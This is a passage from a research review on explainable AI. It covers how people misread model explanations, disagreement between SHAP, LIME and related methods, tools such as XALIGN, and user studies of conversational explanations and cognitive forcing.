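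An often-cited medical test lacked a control like the placebos in the fraud study. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues asked five anaesthesiologists to judge from recorded operations whether a patient's blood oxygen was about to fall too low. The doctors did better with a system that combined a boosted-tree model's risk estimate with SHAP values than alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that no doctor saw the risk estimate without the explanation. The estimate alone might therefore account for the improvement, as the score apparently did for the fraud analysts.

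*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) reports an average of 34.5 participants per study, many more than in the typical visual analytics evaluation. But 21 of the purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer, and the researchers acknowledged this limitation in only six of them. Most teams also wrote their own questionnaires, and almost none reused questions from an earlier study. If one group of doctors rates an explanation 4 out of 5 for clarity and another group rates a different explanation 3.5 on different questions, a hospital can't use those scores to choose between the two explanations.

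### What an explanation leaves out

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether people with legal knowledge would accept a model they considered unacceptable if its explanation looked acceptable. They surveyed 47 law students familiar with bail decisions. The students agreed that a model that predicts whether a defendant will flee or reoffend must not use race or gender. They also said it should use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

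The researchers then built a model from if-then rules that used race and gender and ignored the two desired inputs. They also built three sets of rules as explanations, each giving the same prediction as the model for 97–99% of defendants in the test data. Such close agreement is possible because other columns carry much of the same information as race and gender. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

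| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two desired inputs | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these inputs | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two desired inputs | 88% |

With about ten students per group, the percentages are rough, but a gap between 9% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. The instructions had even warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

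The students applied their knowledge correctly to what they saw, looking for race and gender and rejecting the model when they found them. But they wrongly assumed that an input missing from an explanation is also missing from the model. High fidelity, meaning that the explanation's predictions closely match the model's, doesn't justify that assumption. Six other students could query the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. This result is encouraging, but the group was very small.

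### Does knowing the subject protect a reader?

Domain knowledge helped most when a display showed something plainly senseless or forbidden. The fraud analysts gave lower ratings to explanations built on irrelevant details, someone in the *Sibyl* test questioned the missing birth dates, and the law students rejected a model that openly used race. But the data scientists in the survey by Kaur, Nori and colleagues rated explanations with rearranged column names as no less reasonable than the originals.

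Domain knowledge helped much less when a wrong or incomplete explanation looked sensible. The law students accepted the edited rules, and the insurer's experts accepted three different accounts of the same suspicion. Explanations built on plausible inputs also made the fraud analysts more confident but didn't improve their decisions. People judge an explanation partly by whether it fits what they already believe, and experts have more beliefs that it can fit. Even so, none of these studies shows that experts are easier to mislead than outsiders, because the studies that tested doubtful explanations on experts didn't test the same ones on anyone else.

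Both effects can occur at once. Suppose a tool gives the chip engineer 100 patterns, of which 20 are real. The engineer finds 18 of the real patterns plausible, but also 24 of the 80 false ones. Keeping only the plausible patterns raises the share of real ones from 20% to 43%. This filtering is useful, but more than half of the remaining patterns are still false, and the engineer has a ready explanation for those false patterns.

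These numbers are invented. A researcher could get real ones by planting true and false patterns in a table, including some of each that engineers would expect and some they would find surprising, and then having engineers and outsiders read the same charts. Lakkaraju and Bastani ran one part of such a test, using a misleading explanation designed to look right. They had no comparison group without legal training, so it remains unknown whether that training made the students harder or easier to fool.

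## Which changes to the tools reduce misreading?

The law students and the insurer's fraud experts accepted explanations that looked sensible. Most proposed remedies give readers something to compare an explanation with, such as a second explanation or a prediction of their own. There is little evidence that this works. Of the 542 techniques in Chatzimparmpas's survey, 196 had no evaluation, and tests of newer tools often measure only whether people liked them.

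### When explanation methods disagree

An analyst who sees two different explanations of the same prediction has a reason to doubt both. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so they compared which inputs ranked highest, their order and the signs of their scores.

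Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose two methods explain why a model gave a loan applicant a high risk score:

| Place | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt, raises risk | Debt, raises risk |
| 2 | Income, lowers risk | Income, raises risk |
| 3 | Age, raises risk | Savings, lowers risk |
| 4 | Savings, lowers risk | Age, raises risk |

Both lists contain the same four inputs, so feature agreement is 4/4. Three inputs have the same sign in both lists (sign agreement 3/4), two have the same rank (rank agreement 2/4), and only debt has the same sign and rank (signed rank agreement 1/4). The other two measures compare the order of any inputs the analyst selects. Here, the rank correlation is 0.8 and pairwise rank agreement is 5/6, because age and savings are the only pair in a different order. Neither measure reflects income's opposite signs in the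 two lists, which would probably matter most to the applicant.

One study compared six explanation methods on a neural network that used seven inputs to predict whether a defendant would get a high score from COMPAS, a tool that rates the risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for some defendants. Feature agreement, the overlap between two methods' top five inputs, was higher, but any two lists of five drawn from seven inputs share at least three, and random lists share 3.6 on average. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 inputs.

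Some of this disagreement arises because the methods answer different questions. Take the model 3x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ averages 1 and x₂ averages 2, and a row with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope) | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 3 | 8 |
| SHAP | 0 | 4 |

All three are correct, although they disagree about which input matters more. The COMPAS results fit this account. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes around the row. Gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, and the two methods give identical results for a linear model with a baseline of zero. Methods from different pairs mostly disagreed.

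People can see that two explanations disagree without knowing how to resolve the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons for their choices were a method's theory or publication date (33%) and a match with the person's own intuition (32%). Of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving it, and only two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model.

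*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more. Analysts would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but they might also lose disagreement as a useful warning sign, since the methods could agree and still be wrong.

### XALIGN

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) puts four explanations of a random forest on one screen. The tool draws separate grids for LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models. Each row of a grid is an input, and each column is a range of its values. A red cell means values in that range push the prediction towards the selected class on average, and a blue cell means they push it away. Squares on top of the cells show how many of the forest's decision rules use that range.

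In one demonstration on the German credit data, the forest classified 75.7% of 300 test applicants correctly, compared with about 70% for calling everyone a good risk. All three attribution methods (TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME) and the rules linked savings below 100 Deutschmarks to bad credit. For other instalment plans, the three attribution methods agreed, but the rules showed the opposite effect. TreeSHAP and LIME linked several middle and older age groups to lower risk, while KernelSHAP showed almost no effect for those groups.

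A credit expert couldn't use knowledge of borrowers to settle the disagreement about age, because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values for the same forest. Any difference between them must come from how they fill in missing inputs or from errors in the estimates. Because the methods are related, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between unrelated methods.

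Conflicts between rules and attributions can also mislead, because a rule counts in full even if it affects very few rows. In the other demonstration, a forest classified 2,148 weather events by whether cloud ice appeared in a weather model, in observations or in both. An event's minimum height appeared in many rules, but the cells for that feature were mostly pale. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues attribute such mismatches to splits deep in the trees that few rows reach. Opposite effects that cancel out in a cell's average could produce the same mismatch. Displaying interactions would help to distinguish these two causes, but XALIGN doesn't yet do this.

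Two visualization experts and a meteorological data expert tried the tool in individual interviews. All three agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, and strongly agreed that they would use it on other data. But only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The meteorological expert, who knew less about explanation methods, found it harder to link the rules to the attributions. The study collected ratings and comments, but didn't compare the tool with another or measure whether participants drew correct conclusions. Readers who see two explanations conflict might become more careful, or they might pick the one that matches their intuition.

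### Drawing a chart to test a conclusion

*Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for SHAP charts that lets the reader write down a conclusion and then adapts the chart to test it. A language model, GPT-4o, sorts the conclusion into one of three types: a value read from the chart, a correlation between an input and its attribution, or a comparison between inputs. It then rewrites the conclusion using a template, with menus for anything the reader left out. The tool dims the irrelevant parts of the original chart and adds a different chart if one would suit the conclusion better.

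In one example, a reader looks at a scatter plot for a model of diabetes progression and writes that blood pressure contributes to increased progression in most patients. The tool restates this as a claim it can check, that more patients have a positive attribution for blood pressure than a negative one. It then draws the two groups side by side, and the negative group is visibly larger.

The template has a place for conditions such as "when age is above 65", so it could prompt readers to state which rows a claim covers. However, all three types of claim are about attributions. The reader's sentence about blood pressure sounds like a causal claim, but counting SHAP values can only test what the model does.

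In an online trial with 25 people, 84% called the added charts "very helpful". When people had overlooked an error in a statement, they spotted it 56% of the time after seeing the added charts. No comparison group took a second look at the original chart, so the added charts may not account for all of the improvement. If people only had to say whether the statement was right, guessing again would have corrected about half of the errors.

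### Committing to an answer first

In a follow-up interview, one user of the reverse-mapping tool said that typing a conclusion made him think critically about the data. Other designs prompt readers to commit to a view before they see any chart.

In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw more correct conclusions from a scatter plot if they first draw the trend they expect. They asked 80 crowd workers about 16 relationships, such as the one between programmers' income and free time. Half of the workers drew the expected trend before seeing the plot, and the others saw the plot straight away. Everyone then described what they thought was the true relationship.

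Participants who predicted first were right 54% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the others. Of the correlations they reported, 47.2% were false, compared with 53.5% for the others. This is a real but modest improvement. In a second experiment, adding displays of uncertainty and counterevidence did not significantly improve the results further.

The experiment's design favoured people who trusted their expectations, because Koonchanok and colleagues set the true relationships to match what 40 other workers believed. Someone who ignored the plots and repeated the common opinion would have got every answer right. Predicting first may be less helpful to a chip engineer looking for a fault that nobody expects. The plots also showed raw data, so the experiment doesn't test how people read explanations of a model.

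Evidence is mixed on whether "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept a recommendation, reduce overreliance on AI advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which they did, although people often found the most effective designs frustrating. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

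An explanation can also undo some of the benefit. In a house-price task described in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), participants made their own estimate before seeing the AI's. Those who also saw SHAP values tended to finish closer to the AI's estimate, while those without an explanation stayed closer to their own first estimate. Whether moving toward the AI's estimate is harmful depends on which of the two was nearer the true price.

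*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes withholding the system's recommendation. Instead, the user chooses a hypothesis, and the system provides evidence for and against it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested this by having people sort houses into low, medium and high prices. They made better decisions than with recommendations or explanations alone, and took no longer. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in a later experiment, in which people made little use of the evidence.

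### Explanations in words

Some readers prefer text to charts. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts consulted about explanations under European data protection law found SHAP plots confusing, and one said they usually understood written text better. XALIGN's testers suggested adding a written summary. Only 31 of the techniques in Chatzimparmpas's survey describe results in words, but language models have made such descriptions much easier to produce.

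*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard with three kinds of chat. The 306 participants judged ten loan applications with 11 inputs each. They first decided alone, then saw advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time before they could change their decision. The dashboard offered five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, partial dependence plots and what-if edits. Two guided chats offered the same explanations through menus, and one of these also referred back to the inputs the participant had named as important. In the third chat, participants could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4.

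| Explanations | Final decisions correct | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Guided chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Guided chat with the person's own reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

The third and fourth columns cover only applications where the participant's first decision differed from the AI's. With any kind of explanation, people were much more likely to abandon a correct decision for wrong advice, even though they had committed to an answer first. The GPT-4 group made this switch most often, and significantly more often than the dashboard group. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and no group's average reached the 70% they would have scored by always following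 the AI's advice.

According to the abstract, the conversational interface improved understanding, but the tests found no significant advantage over the dashboard. On an objective measure, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations. This measure compared the three inputs that people said had influenced their own decision with SHAP's ranking of the model's inputs. It is an imperfect test of understanding, because someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would get a low score.

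GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current assistant would probably make fewer mistakes. But He and colleagues think the chat's fluency made people overestimate how much they understood, and better language alone wouldn't fix that.

A more recent experiment also found no clear benefit from conversation (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026, *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*). The 42 participants saw the curves of an additive model that predicted bike rentals. One group could question an assistant based on an OpenAI language model, and the other had written answers to common questions. The chat group answered 50% of questions about the model correctly, and the other group 47%. Their scores for finding the model's errors were 34% and 31%. Neither difference was significant. The researchers don't expect a larger sample to change the results much, but a rough 95%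 interval for the difference in understanding runs from 9 points worse with chat to 15 points better.

The content of a written explanation may matter more than its form. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactuals for tabular data, which describe a change that would reverse a prediction. Some gave a single value, such as an income of $42,000, and others a range, such as $40,000 to $45,000. People who saw ranges understood the model significantly better than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw single values did not. These comparisons with the control group don't by themselves prove that ranges are better than single values, but the benefit from ranges is one of the few findings of improved actual understanding. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) also tested text explanations,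 but it relied on questionnaire ratings and on which version people said they understood better.

### Agents that analyse tables

Language-model agents can also carry out the analysis themselves. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026) reviews 58 systems that answer questions from tables, some built on such agents. It describes an analysis as a graph of operations, each linked to the data it uses. If a system shows this graph, an analyst can check which rows the system filtered out or how it calculated an average.

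Some evidence suggests that visible steps help. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people could better verify and correct a data analysis when the system divided it into editable steps and assumptions. It also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Checking a filter and a row count easily meets that condition, but checking a long program might not.

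An agent can carry out every step correctly and still give a misleading answer. In an example from Gomm and colleagues, a public-health officer asks for the average nitrogen dioxide level in each borough. Even if the agent calculated every average correctly, the figures would reflect where the sensors are rather than where people breathe. Gomm and colleagues found that benchmarks mostly check whether an answer is valid and rarely measure how well it serves the person who asked. An agent can also search many more subsets than a person could, so the analyst has even more reason to check its findings on held-out rows.

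### Models with exact curves

Replacing the network with an additive model avoids some of these problems, because the curves on the screen show exactly what the model computes. The curves also make it easier to see why explanation methods differ. An input's interventional SHAP value is the height of its curve for that row minus the curve's average height, while LIME's coefficient, with a small enough neighbourhood, is the curve's slope at that point.

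An additive model can be less accurate when inputs interact, as in Enouen and Liu's bike-rental data. Although its curves are exact, people can still misread them. In the 2024 experiment by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, readers of an additive model's charts did about as badly as readers of SHAP charts.

Participants in Kruschel and colleagues' study had better conditions for spotting errors. The researchers had trained the additive model on too little data, so some of its curves were implausible, such as one that showed more bike rentals in strong winds. They told participants that the model was imperfect and paid a bonus for accurate predictions. Participants also practised with feedback on 16 cases, and the model had predicted half of those cases badly.

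On new cases, participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. Yet they answered only about half of the questions about the model correctly (guessing would give 20%) and identified only a third of the ranges where it was most wrong (guessing would give 17%). They may have beaten the model partly through common sense about cycling in bad weather. Every participant saw the curves, so the experiment can't show how much the curves helped.

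Correlated inputs remain a problem even for a reader who understands every curve. When two inputs always move together, additive models with different curves can make identical predictions, as x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ did.

Causal misreading remains too. In Martin and Haufe's breakfast example, the best possible model is already additive if it predicts the log odds of diabetes, the logarithm of the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. With G for the glucose reading and C for carbohydrate, it is

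log odds = 0.4G − 0.16C + constant

The curve for carbohydrate is a straight line that falls by 0.16 for each extra unit. The curve is exact, and no other model could predict better from these two inputs, but eating more carbohydrate at breakfast still wouldn't prevent diabetes.
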